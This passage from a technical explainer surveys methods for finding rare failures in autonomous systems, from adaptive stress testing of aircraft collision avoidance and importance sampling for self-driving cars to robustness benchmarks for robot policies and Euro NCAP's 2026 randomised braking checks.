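Lee and colleagues ran this search on 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 100 with three. They found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the two-aircraft situations and 25 of the three-aircraft ones. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft situations.

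These percentages measure the success of the search, not the risk to aircraft. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions occurred about 0.017 per cent of the time with a later version of ACAS X, compared with 0.022 per cent with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. In the other 82 two-aircraft situations, the search found no collision, which could mean either that none was possible or that the search missed one.

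Many of the failures were implausible. In some, a pilot flew in the opposite direction to the instruction for five seconds before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated toward another just as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered these cases even rarer than their model implied, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives instructions, and the simulator did not include those warnings. Adaptive stress testing finds the most likely failure under the disturbance model, so an error in that model can make an unrealistic failure look likely.

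A more useful finding involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate, so they came closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew that coordination in pairs could cause this and were working on the problem.

The team also looked for cases where one system failed and the other did not. They ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded the search for producing a collision in one and a wide miss in the other. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flights in which only ACAS X failed, and a second search of the same size found 39 in which only TCAS failed. The search kept the ten best flights from each starting situation, so several may be variants of one another. Counting starting situations instead avoids this and gives a clearer difference, with 10 for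 ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

Finding the most likely failure is not enough to estimate how often the system fails, even if that failure is realistic. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others are each half as likely. The total failure probability is then about 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 times that of the most likely failure.

### The cross-entropy method

Importance sampling can estimate the total, but it needs a distribution that produces failures often. In the drone example, the tester knew that the gusts should be centred near 4. The *cross-entropy method* finds a suitable distribution by trial:

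1. Start with the real distribution of conditions.
2. Draw a batch of conditions from the current distribution and run the system under test in each.
3. Set a temporary failure limit so that a chosen fraction of the batch, usually the worst 1 to 20 per cent, counts as failing. Once this limit would go past the real one, use the real one.
4. Weight the failing runs as before and fit a new distribution to them.
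5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the distribution produces enough real failures. Then draw new trials from it and use those for the estimate.

For the drone, suppose the tester counts the worst 10 per cent of each batch as failures and adjusts only the centre of the distribution. In large batches, the first temporary limit is 1.28, and the gusts above it average 1.76, which becomes the new centre. The second limit is 3.04, which moves the centre to 3.32. In the third batch, more than 10 per cent of the gusts exceed the real limit of 4, so the tester uses that limit and the centre moves to 4.23. The final estimate again takes about 450 trials.

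The method can only choose from the type of distribution the tester gives it. If the drone also crashes in gusts below −4, the best centre for a single bell curve of fixed width is 0, where crashes are as rare as before. A mixture of two bell curves would work, but the tester would need to know that one curve is not enough.

### A simulated highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method to test self-driving software on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks that imitated recorded human drivers controlled the five other cars on the road. The method could vary all the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 weights in the network that controlled the other five.

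A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (the time left before a crash if nothing changed) fell below a set limit. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a controller that relied mainly on lidar, a laser distance sensor.

| Limit (seconds) | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs |
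|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The method reduced the error most for the rarer events and hardly at all at 0.20 seconds. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the largest test's estimate. The gap could be due to chance, but a sampling distribution that rarely produces some kinds of dangerous runs would also tend to give low estimates.

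The comparison also leaves out the runs used to find the distribution. With the settings that O'Kelly and colleagues report, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If they had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

The method was more worthwhile for a second controller, which used camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. Finding a distribution took only 20,000 runs, and another 50,000 gave an estimate of 59 dangerous runs per million at the strictest limit, with a standard error of 18. Plain sampling with all 70,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 29.

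To produce dangerous runs, the method had learned to box in the test car and to make the cars behind it about 20 per cent faster. Many of these runs ended in sideswipes, partly because the team measured the time to collision from the centre of the car. A car's side is closer to its centre than its front or rear is, so side collisions produced the lowest scores. Measuring from the bodywork could have led the search to a different mix of crashes.

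### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Multilevel splitting* does not require the tester to choose a type of distribution. It breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. With 1,000 runs per level, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 conditions from the real distribution, run them and sort them by score.
2. Set a level that the worst 100 runs have passed. The estimated probability of passing it is 0.1.
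3. Discard the other 900 and copy the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again.
4. Make several small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that take it back across the level. The changes must also keep the copies in line with how likely each condition really is.
5. Set the next level in the same way and repeat until the level reaches a real failure. Then multiply the fractions.

For the original drone, the levels would be near gusts of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32 per cent of gusts above 3.72 are also above 4, so the result is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. With ten changes per copy, this takes about 41,000 runs. If the copies at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 20 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 800,000 runs to reach that error. The real error is larger because copies of the same run stay partly alike.

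Corso and colleagues note that splitting works better than the cross-entropy method when there are many quantities to vary. But splitting depends on a score that gets worse before a failure. If a drone's software crashes whenever a sensor reads exactly zero, a score based on the distance to the nearest obstacle won't get worse beforehand, so splitting would be as likely to discard runs close to this failure as any others. It can also lose one kind of failure at an early level if another kind has worse scores there, because every later run is derived from the runs that were kept.

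### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Long runs make importance sampling harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. Over 100 steps, a weight of 1.1 per step gives the run a weight of nearly 14,000, while 0.9 per step gives it less than 0.00003, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by changing the traffic only at critical moments. The other cars normally behave as in recorded driving. When a crash is possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All other steps have an importance weight of 1.

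Training such a network is difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful. The team therefore removed every non-critical step from the training data and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". In a preliminary test whose only aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

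To estimate the crash rate, the team simulated a self-driving car on 400 metres of two-lane highway. In natural traffic, it crashed about once in 6 million runs. They aimed for a 90 per cent confidence interval extending 30 per cent either side of the estimate, which takes about 30 crashes and therefore 190 million runs. With the trained traffic, the car crashed about once in 300 runs, and 91,000 runs gave the same precision. Those runs produced about 290 crashes, but their weights differed so much that they were only as informative as 30 crashes in natural traffic. The 91,000 runs do not include the driving needed to train the network.

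The same traffic also gave accurate results for a second self-driving controller, with about a thousandth as many runs as natural traffic would need. The team then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks with virtual cars around it. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would have taken more than 20 million runs on each with natural traffic.

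In an early version of the training, Feng and colleagues collected data with the same network they were training. The crash rate rose during training, which suggested success, but later tests with the resulting traffic underestimated the car's true crash rate. The reward no longer matched the real uncertainty of the estimate, so they switched to collecting data with a separate, fixed rule. They could detect the error because they had also simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic. A tester who uses importance sampling because such a comparison takes too much computation might miss the error. The method varied only the traffic and the road layout, so its estimates do not cover failures caused by weather.

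### Choosing tests with a language model

Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, use a large language model to look for the conditions in which an image-recognition system fails. The name refers to the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system should work reliably. The tester lists the conditions in words, and the process then runs as follows:

1. The language model chooses one option from each category, such as "sunset", "overcast" and "tall mountains".
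2. Software turns the description into an image or video and runs the system under test on it.
3. Gaussian processes, the kind of statistical model that BayRn uses, update their predictions of where the system fails.
4. The language model chooses the next test from the results so far. In a set fraction of steps, for example one in ten, the statistical models choose it instead.
5. At the end, the language model summarizes the failures in words.

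In a first experiment, the system under test had to recognize handwritten digits and their colours, 100 combinations in all. The researchers created known weaknesses by leaving some combinations out of its training. The language model found the failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when ten random combinations were, because it could predict the rest of a pattern from a few examples.

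They then tested AirTrack, which detects other aircraft in camera images. Five categories (time of day, cloud, background, season and weather) gave 1,440 combinations. The process found failures faster when the statistical models chose some of the tests than when those tests were random. It found far fewer failures with neither statistical nor random choices. Letting the language model decide when to consult the statistical models also worked much worse, partly because it sometimes repeated tests.

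Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a search which concentrates on known patterns can miss unrelated failures. It can also find irrelevant ones, since the 1,440 combinations include a thunderstorm under a clear sky. Another AI model generated the background images, so AirTrack may sometimes have failed because of a flaw in the image rather than the weather it was meant to show. A tester could run all 1,440 combinations, so the search saves effort mainly when each test takes a lot of time or money, or when the list is much longer. The search cannot find problems caused by conditions missing from the list, such as a dirty lens.

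## Finding which condition or component causes a failure

A failed run usually combines several unusual conditions, and perhaps only one or two of them caused the failure. Suppose a delivery robot hits a kerb in simulation with sun glare, a steering delay and a worn wheel. If the tester saved the random seed, they can replay the run with one condition at a time set back to normal. The robot still crashes with a new wheel, but it doesn't crash when either the glare or the delay is removed, so this crash needed both. Other runs may differ, so the tester has to repeat the comparison with many seeds before generalizing.

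### One condition at a time, or all together

Testers more often start from normal conditions and add one change at a time. The table shows hypothetical failure rates for the robot.

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No glare | 2% | 2% |
| Glare | 2% | 42% |

Adding only glare or only delay leaves the failure rate at 2 per cent, so this procedure would rule out both as causes. But the two conditions *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) notes that changing one factor at a time is widely criticised as a sole method for this reason. Removing one condition at a time from a failed run has the opposite weakness. If glare and delay could each cause the crash alone, removing only one would not prevent it, so neither would seem to matter.

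Varying everything at random avoids both problems. If ten conditions are each present in half of the runs, independently of one another, any two occur together in about a quarter of the runs. A thousand runs then include about 250 with both glare and delay, while testing every combination of the ten conditions once would take 1,024. But ten conditions form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level about two pairs would seem to interact by chance. A tester who finds a suspicious pair should check it on new runs.

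Varying conditions independently helps show which one causes a failure. Sampling a low battery and weak motors together makes a test more realistic, but if they always occur together, no number of runs can separate their effects.

Testers can also start from the failures in random runs and check which conditions are unusually common among them. In the example, if all four combinations are equally common, glare is present in half of all runs but in 92 per cent of failures. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, does this for many conditions at once. It uses a neural network to estimate how scene parameters, such as the distance to an object or the displacement of a camera, are distributed in successful runs and in failed runs.

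### Sensitivity indices

Variance-based sensitivity indices, also called Sobol indices, measure how much of the variation in a result Y comes from each condition Xᵢ. There are two for each condition:

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all conditions except Xᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains by itself, after averaging over the other conditions. The total index Tᵢ is the average share that remains when every other condition is fixed, so it includes interactions. If Tᵢ is larger than Sᵢ, Xᵢ interacts with at least one other condition.

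For the robot, let Y be the failure rate in each cell of the table. The four rates average 12 per cent and have a variance of 300 (in squared percentage points). The average rate is 22 per cent with glare and 2 per cent without it, which gives a variance of 100, so the first-order index of glare is one third. Glare has no effect without delay, but with delay it raises the rate from 2 to 42 per cent, which gives a variance of 400. These two variances, 0 and 400, average 200, so the total index of glare is two thirds. The indices for delay are the same, and the interaction between glare and delay accounts for the remaining third of the variance.

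These Sobol indices depend on the chosen distribution as well as on the robot. If glare occurred in only one run in ten, its first-order index would rise to 0.47 and delay's would fall to 0.05, even though the robot and the four failure rates stayed the same. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), Sobol indices also require independent parameters and a single-number result.

Sobol indices can take many runs to estimate. A standard sampling scheme needs N(d + 2) runs for d conditions, where N is the size of the basic sample. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) used N = 8,192, which was easy because its model of a wireless network was a set of formulas. With ten conditions and a simulator that takes one second per run, the same sample would need 98,304 runs, or about 27 hours. The Morris method needs fewer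 runs and can be used first to find which conditions are worth studying this closely. It changes one condition at a time, but from many random starting points, so glare would sometimes be added to a run that already had a delay.

A tester can find where failures begin, which an index does not show, by varying one quantity in small steps. In one simulated task from *WorldFailBench* (2026), a robot always succeeded when a cup was shifted by 20 centimetres and always failed when it was shifted by 24.

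### Small changes to familiar tasks

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bowl on a stove. By 2025, many vision-language-action models, the kind that Choi and colleagues trained, succeeded in more than 90 per cent of trials. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks separately and tested ten models. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for three of them.

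| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT trained without a wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

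The first two columns help explain the failures with a moved camera. The viewpoint changes affected only the external camera, so a model with a second camera on the wrist still had one familiar view. The rows are harder to compare with one another, because changes of viewpoint and changes of wording have no common unit. Some changes were also large, such as moving the camera twice as far away.

The models seemed fairly robust to new wording, but they may have either understood it or ignored the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues changed the instructions in ways that should have affected behaviour. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, though much worse on tasks with many steps. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero. For example, when told to pick up the butter, the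 robot picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task.

They also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per pair. If two changes acted independently, each would multiply the success rate by the same factor whether or not the other was present. The third column shows the success rate expected in that case, starting from 97.1 per cent.

| Pair of changes | Success with each alone (%) | Predicted for both (%) | Observed for both (%) |
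|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8 and 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and noise | 85.8 and 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Layout and lighting | 71.8 and 82.1 | 60.7 | 57.2 |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3 and 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

All 15 pairs of changes did worse than predicted for independent effects, 12 of them significantly. For example, a new background did little harm alone but much more when the camera had also moved. However, the size and even the direction of an interaction depend on how "independent" is defined. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by 39.8 percentage points, and a new starting pose lowered it by 58. Adding these losses would predict a success rate below zero, so by that standard the pair did better than expected.

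Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera was 92.8 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for a version trained on the original tasks. The new demonstrations included other viewpoints but no new starting poses, and success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The small gain on this held-out variation shows that the robustness spread little beyond the kinds of change in the training data.

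Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, attribute the high original scores to LIBERO's test tasks, which are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. A model can therefore succeed by repeating a memorized movement. The team moved objects further, changed their appearance, reworded instructions, altered the tasks and replaced the surroundings, running 50 trials per task. OpenVLA and π0 failed every trial once an object was more than about 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. A newer model, π0.5, tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

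Individual runs show what the models had learned. With the salad dressing removed from the scene, the robot still reached for the dressing's usual spot and closed its gripper on air. With a string of random letters as the instruction, it picked up the salad dressing as usual. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

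Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus overall and 96.2 per cent with new starting poses. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75 per cent of the original LIBERO trials and, without further training, in 80.03 per cent of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or most of their models could solve, so the LIBERO-Plus scores don't measure how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

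### A component alone and in the closed loop

Engineers can test a driving network in isolation from the car by giving it recorded images and comparing its steering commands with the correct ones. This is quick, but the commands have no effect on the next image. In a *closed loop*, the car moves according to each command, so an error changes the next image the network receives.

Suppose a neural network steers a car at 20 kilometres per hour and its heading is always 1 degree off. If the error alternates between left and right with each image, it cancels out. If the error is always to the left, the car drifts by about 10 centimetres a second and reaches a parked car within seconds, unless the network corrects the drift. The mean squared error on recorded images is the same in both cases.

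*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that when offline tests on recorded images disagreed with online tests in a closed loop, the offline tests always gave the more favourable result. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) added that large errors in offline tests always led to severe safety violations in online tests. If both findings hold, offline tests would miss dangers but raise no false alarms.

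Tests on a real car do not support the second half of that conclusion. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the camera and lidar data of a Volkswagen Passat in 72 ways, including simulated rain, blur and missing points. They first applied the changes to a 128-second recording, then replayed recordings on the car's computers to find out which changes ran fast enough for live use. Finally, they altered the live data while the car drove at 20 kilometres per hour along a public street with parked cars. One system they tested was a network that turned camera images directly into steering. The other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them with separate software.

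The table lists some results for the camera network. The error is the mean squared change in steering on the recording, at whichever of five strengths had the largest effect.

| Change to the image | Error on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 1.88 | Finished at full strength |
| Evened-out brightness levels | 1.30 | Finished at full strength |
| Objects pasted over the image | 0.84 | Oversteered at the three highest strengths |
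| Glass blur | 0.50 | Oversteered at the three highest strengths |
| Pixelation | 0.39 | Oversteered at full strength |
| Filter that keeps only fine detail | 0.10 | Collided at full strength, near the end |

Each setting got only about one drive, so some of these results may be due to chance. Across all settings, the rank correlation between error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But none of the five settings with the largest errors on the recording was among the five worst on the road.

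For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was only 0.40. When points were thinned out, the system lost about a quarter of its detections on the recording, yet the car still finished with the thinning at full strength. Scattered false points removed less than 4 per cent of detections, but the car failed at every strength. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked cars briefly vanish and reappear during the drives, which an average does not reveal. A system that misses an obstacle in 5 of 100 scans has a detection rate of 95 per cent, but if those five scans are consecutive, at five scans a second, the car travels more than five metres without detecting the obstacle.

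The team also retrained the camera network with altered images added to its original data. They tested each network on three drives in each of four real conditions: wet ground, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops. The retrained network finished all 12 drives, while the original finished only one. Both finished all three drives in normal conditions. This is good evidence that training on the altered images helped the network handle real disturbances, though only on the street where both networks had trained.

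### Telling impossible tasks from agent errors

Sometimes neither the controller nor any of its components is at fault. A simulator that places obstacles at random may block every route to the goal. *Differential testing* runs two independent systems on the same input and investigates when their results differ. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, built a tool called AIProbe that uses this idea to separate impossible tasks from errors by the agent:

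1. Generate varied environments by Latin hypercube sampling. This divides the range of each parameter into, say, 100 equal parts and draws one value from each part, so 100 environments cover every range evenly.
2. Generate tasks in each environment, each with a starting state and a goal.
3. Let a planner look for a safe sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's weights or model of the world. It tries sequences in the simulator and backs up when one ends badly. If it finds no plan, a second, systematic search checks whether the task really is impossible.
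4. Run the agent on the tasks that the planner solved, and count any failure as an agent error. Count tasks without a solution as environment errors.

The researchers generated 10,000 tests per random seed. They tested the original agents and versions with deliberate defects, such as missing inputs. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Domain | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Errors, original agent | Errors, agent with missing inputs |
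|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with lava tiles | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Flappy Bird, a video game | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |

Counting failures alone can be misleading. The original lava agent failed 68 per cent of the time, but only on tasks that had no solution. The aircraft agent made fewer errors when the distance to the other aircraft was missing from its inputs, because it flew faster and so avoided some collisions. However, the paper's tables are inconsistent about how often the original aircraft agent failed, with totals from 54 to 483.

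A working plan proves that a task is possible, but a search that finds no plan may have stopped too soon. In Flappy Bird, about 7,700 of the 10,000 searches ran out of time, so most tests there remain unclassified. The planner also needs a simulator that responds identically every time, so Mehta and colleagues could not classify failures in a fifth domain, a two-legged walker whose physics engine is not fully repeatable.

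The planner can try out actions in the simulator before choosing one, which a real agent cannot do. In the example from Chen and colleagues, nothing shows which of ten first actions is right, and a wrong choice is irreversible. A planner could try all ten, and AIProbe would then count every wrong guess as an agent error, although no agent could have known which action was right. AIProbe also does not identify the defect behind an agent error. In the lava grid, it counted the same number of errors for agents with missing inputs, a faulty reward or both.

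### When a method needs more than black-box access

AIProbe needs only a simulator and an agent it can run. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that also needs no access to the driving software's internals. Foresee uses vehicles' recorded positions, speeds and turning rates to find near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. It cuts out a short stretch around each near miss, changes the nearest vehicle's model or steering, and reruns the stretch. It exposed 129 per cent more failures than choosing stretches at random. The new steering angle can be anywhere in the simulator's range, so some of these crashes may have been unavoidable for any driver.

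Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, searched for patterns of up to ten small circles of noise that would make a camera-guided rover leave its track. They chose where to put the circles using Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually turns a black image into the real one and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the steering along the way. This requires access to the network's internals to compute the derivatives of its output, which a vendor's sealed program would not normally provide.

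The search scored each pattern by how much it changed the steering on 51 representative images, and the researchers then tried the resulting patterns in a driving simulator. In the median search, 70 per cent of the patterns sent the rover off the track, compared with 57.5 per cent for the same search without the pixel information and 53.85 per cent for a simpler random search. Using the pixel information made each search take about 30 per cent longer. At least some of the patterns that changed the steering on still images did not send the rover off the track in the simulator.

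The team tested 60 patterns on the real rover and compared each result with two simulated runs. Half of the patterns had caused failures in simulation. Of the 61 simulated runs that failed, 58 used patterns that also made the real rover fail. However, the real rover also failed on the patterns used in 28 of the 59 simulated runs that ended safely. The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may partly explain the difference.

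Other methods, such as the one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), read the network's internal activity during a run. Someone without access to the network's internals can instead fit a simpler, readable model to the controller's inputs and outputs. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) uses such a model to work out which sensor is faulty. According to the paper, a model that copies the controller's actions accurately in normal conditions may still fail to diagnose faults. The method was tested on one controller in simulation, and diagnosing several faults at once remains future work.

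## Random variation in Euro NCAP's 2026 car tests

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars. Since 2014 it has tested emergency braking systems, which brake without the driver when they detect a likely collision. It treats the whole car as a black box. A laboratory drives the car at a foam vehicle or a dummy pedestrian on a test track and records the impact speed if the car hits the target. In January 2026, Euro NCAP introduced a procedure that combines a wider range of test conditions, small disturbances and random checks.

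### Tuning a car to the test

A consumer rating has to treat every car alike, so Euro NCAP publishes its test conditions in detail. Manufacturers can tune a car to those conditions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) describes an older test in which the car followed another car that suddenly braked. The test used one combination of speeds and one alignment of the two cars, with two following distances and two rates of braking. A system that worked in those four cases earned full marks, even if it failed at other speeds.

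Engineers can overfit a car to its safety tests, much as training can overfit a controller to a handful of domains. In a 2025 interview for Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's driver-assistance tests, said that some manufacturers were "sub-optimising" their systems to do well in the tests and not on the road, while others designed consistently for real traffic. He did not name any manufacturers.

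### Four cars and small changes

To find out how sensitive cars were to the exact test conditions, Euro NCAP's researchers took four cars and two standard tests. In one test, an adult runs across the road from the far side. In the other, a stationary car blocks the lane. The researchers then made small changes:

- They put a speed bump, traffic cones, a roadside object or a parked car near the car's path.
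- They dressed the pedestrian in dark clothes or a high-visibility jacket, changed the movement of the legs, or added a second pedestrian.
- They placed a cyclist so as to hide part of the pedestrian.
- They turned the stationary car by 45, 135 or 180 degrees.
- They steered the test car in a gentle wave, 0.2 or 0.4 metres off its path.

Some cars that scored well in the standard tests lost much of their braking performance after a minor change, such as a few cones along the road. In a related test with a cyclist crossing from the far side, a car parked on the near side could have the same effect. Turning the target slightly also reduced some cars' performance disproportionately. Overall, Palao and colleagues found that changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position reduced performance more often than changes to its appearance or surroundings did.

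Changing only the speeds and the point of impact reduced performance less. Most systems coped except when they had very little time to react, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction and would have hit the car near its edge.

These results show that a car with good scores could still have fragile systems, but they are weak evidence of deliberate tuning, because traffic cones might confuse a braking system even if nobody had designed it around the test. The research was also exploratory. Four cars cannot represent the whole market, and for each car and each change, Palao and colleagues report only whether performance dropped in none, fewer than half, more than half or all of the runs.

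### From 4 test cases to 77

The 2026 version of the braking-car test has eleven speeds, from 30 to 130 kilometres per hour, and seven impact locations. The impact location is the point across the width of the test car where the middle of the rear of the car in front would hit it. At 50 per cent the two cars are in line. At −25 and 125 per cent, the middle of the car in front is beyond the edge of the test car, so only their corners would collide.

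Together these make a grid of 77 cells. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) divides such grids into a *standard range* for basic performance and an *extended range* for harder cases, such as higher speeds or a smaller overlap. In every cell of this grid, the test car follows one second behind the car in front, which brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The old test varied only the following distance and the braking rate. These variations are now among the *robustness layers*, which are additional disturbances that a laboratory can apply to a cell of the standard range.

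The frontal collision tests are worth 60 points, with 48 for the standard range, 6 for the extended range and 6 for the robustness layers. Tests of unintended lane departure have roughly the same 80/10/10 split. Low-speed tests, such as pulling away from a junction, have wider ranges but no robustness layers yet.

### Predictions and random checks

No laboratory could run every cell for every car, so the manufacturer predicts the results and Euro NCAP checks a random sample:

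1. Before testing begins, the manufacturer predicts a colour for each cell, based in most tests on how fast the car would hit the target. For a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 kilometres per hour, green means no impact, yellow an impact at up to 10, orange up to 20, brown up to 30 and red anything faster. In the standard range these colours earn 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The manufacturer can base its prediction on simulation or simply claim it, with no further evidence.
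2. Euro NCAP randomly selects three to five standard-range cells and two extended-range cells in each scenario, leaving out those with a red prediction.
3. It also draws one robustness layer for the scenario from those the manufacturer has claimed the car can handle. The laboratory applies this layer to all the standard-range checks.
4. If the car does worse than predicted with the layer present, it fails that layer for the scenario. The laboratory repeats the test without the layer and leaves it out of the remaining checks.
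5. If the car misses its prediction without a layer, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both.
6. The share of checks passed determines how many of the predicted points the car keeps.

To allow for differences between laboratories, an impact speed up to 2 kilometres per hour outside the predicted band still counts as a pass. For some of the harsher disturbances, the detailed conditions require only that the result is not red. For example, if the car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, a car predicted green may hit it at low speed and still pass. If the car in front brakes at only 2, the result has to be at least as good as predicted.

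A car that fails the same layer in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, fails that layer in every scenario with that kind of road user. It can earn points for layers in a scenario only if it scores at least 50 per cent of the standard-range points in that scenario, so robustness cannot make up for poor basic performance.

The table shows the nine layers that apply to the braking-car test.

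| Layer | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person takes over from the steering and speed robots | Track test if drawn |
| Acceleration | The car in front brakes harder or more gently | Track test if drawn |
| Starting position | The gap is half a second shorter or longer | Track test if drawn |
| Type of target | A van or lorry replaces the car | Manufacturer's road data |
| Appearance | The target has a different colour or shape | Manufacturer's road data |
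| Weather | Rain, fog, dirt or ice | Manufacturer's road data |
| Night | Near darkness | Manufacturer's road data, track test on request |
| Sun glare | Low sun | Manufacturer's road data |
| Clutter | Another vehicle drives beside or in front of the target | Manufacturer's road data, track test on request |

### What a false claim would gain

Because the checks are chosen at random, a manufacturer gains no points on average by exaggerating its predictions. Suppose it predicts green for every standard-range cell in a scenario, but the car would score red in a fifth of them. With three random checks, the car passes all three about 51 per cent of the time and exactly two about 38 per cent of the time. If no simulation was supplied to support the prediction, the car keeps all its points after three passes, 67 per cent after two and none after fewer. It earns 77 per cent of the points on average,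 while an honest prediction would have earned 80 per cent. With supporting simulation, a single pass would also earn 33 per cent, which raises the average to 80 per cent, the same as for an honest prediction.

Three checks reveal little about any one scenario, but Euro NCAP runs up to 79 standard-range tests on the track across 25 frontal scenarios. If 5 per cent of a manufacturer's predictions were wrong, the chance of 79 tests finding none of the errors would be less than 2 per cent.

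The random draw also makes narrow tuning less useful. The manufacturer knows the whole grid but not which cells the laboratory will test, so it has to make the car work in all the cells it claims. A car that brakes correctly in all 77 combinations of speed and position probably also does so at the speeds in between, much as a controller trained on more domains usually does better on unseen ones. The draw is designed to check the manufacturer's predictions, and it does not estimate how often the car would fail in traffic, because Euro NCAP does not choose cells according to how often drivers meet those conditions.

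Manufacturers have less incentive to be honest about the robustness layers. In the braking-car test, all nine layers share 0.2 points, so each is worth about 0.02. If a manufacturer claims all three track-tested layers and one of the claims is false, Euro NCAP has a two-in-three chance of drawing one of the other two. As the rules are written, a car that fails a layer in one scenario loses only the points for that layer, which it would not have earned with an honest claim. The main deterrent is therefore the rule that a second failure removes the layer from every scenario with the same kind of road user.

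### Dependence on manufacturers' evidence

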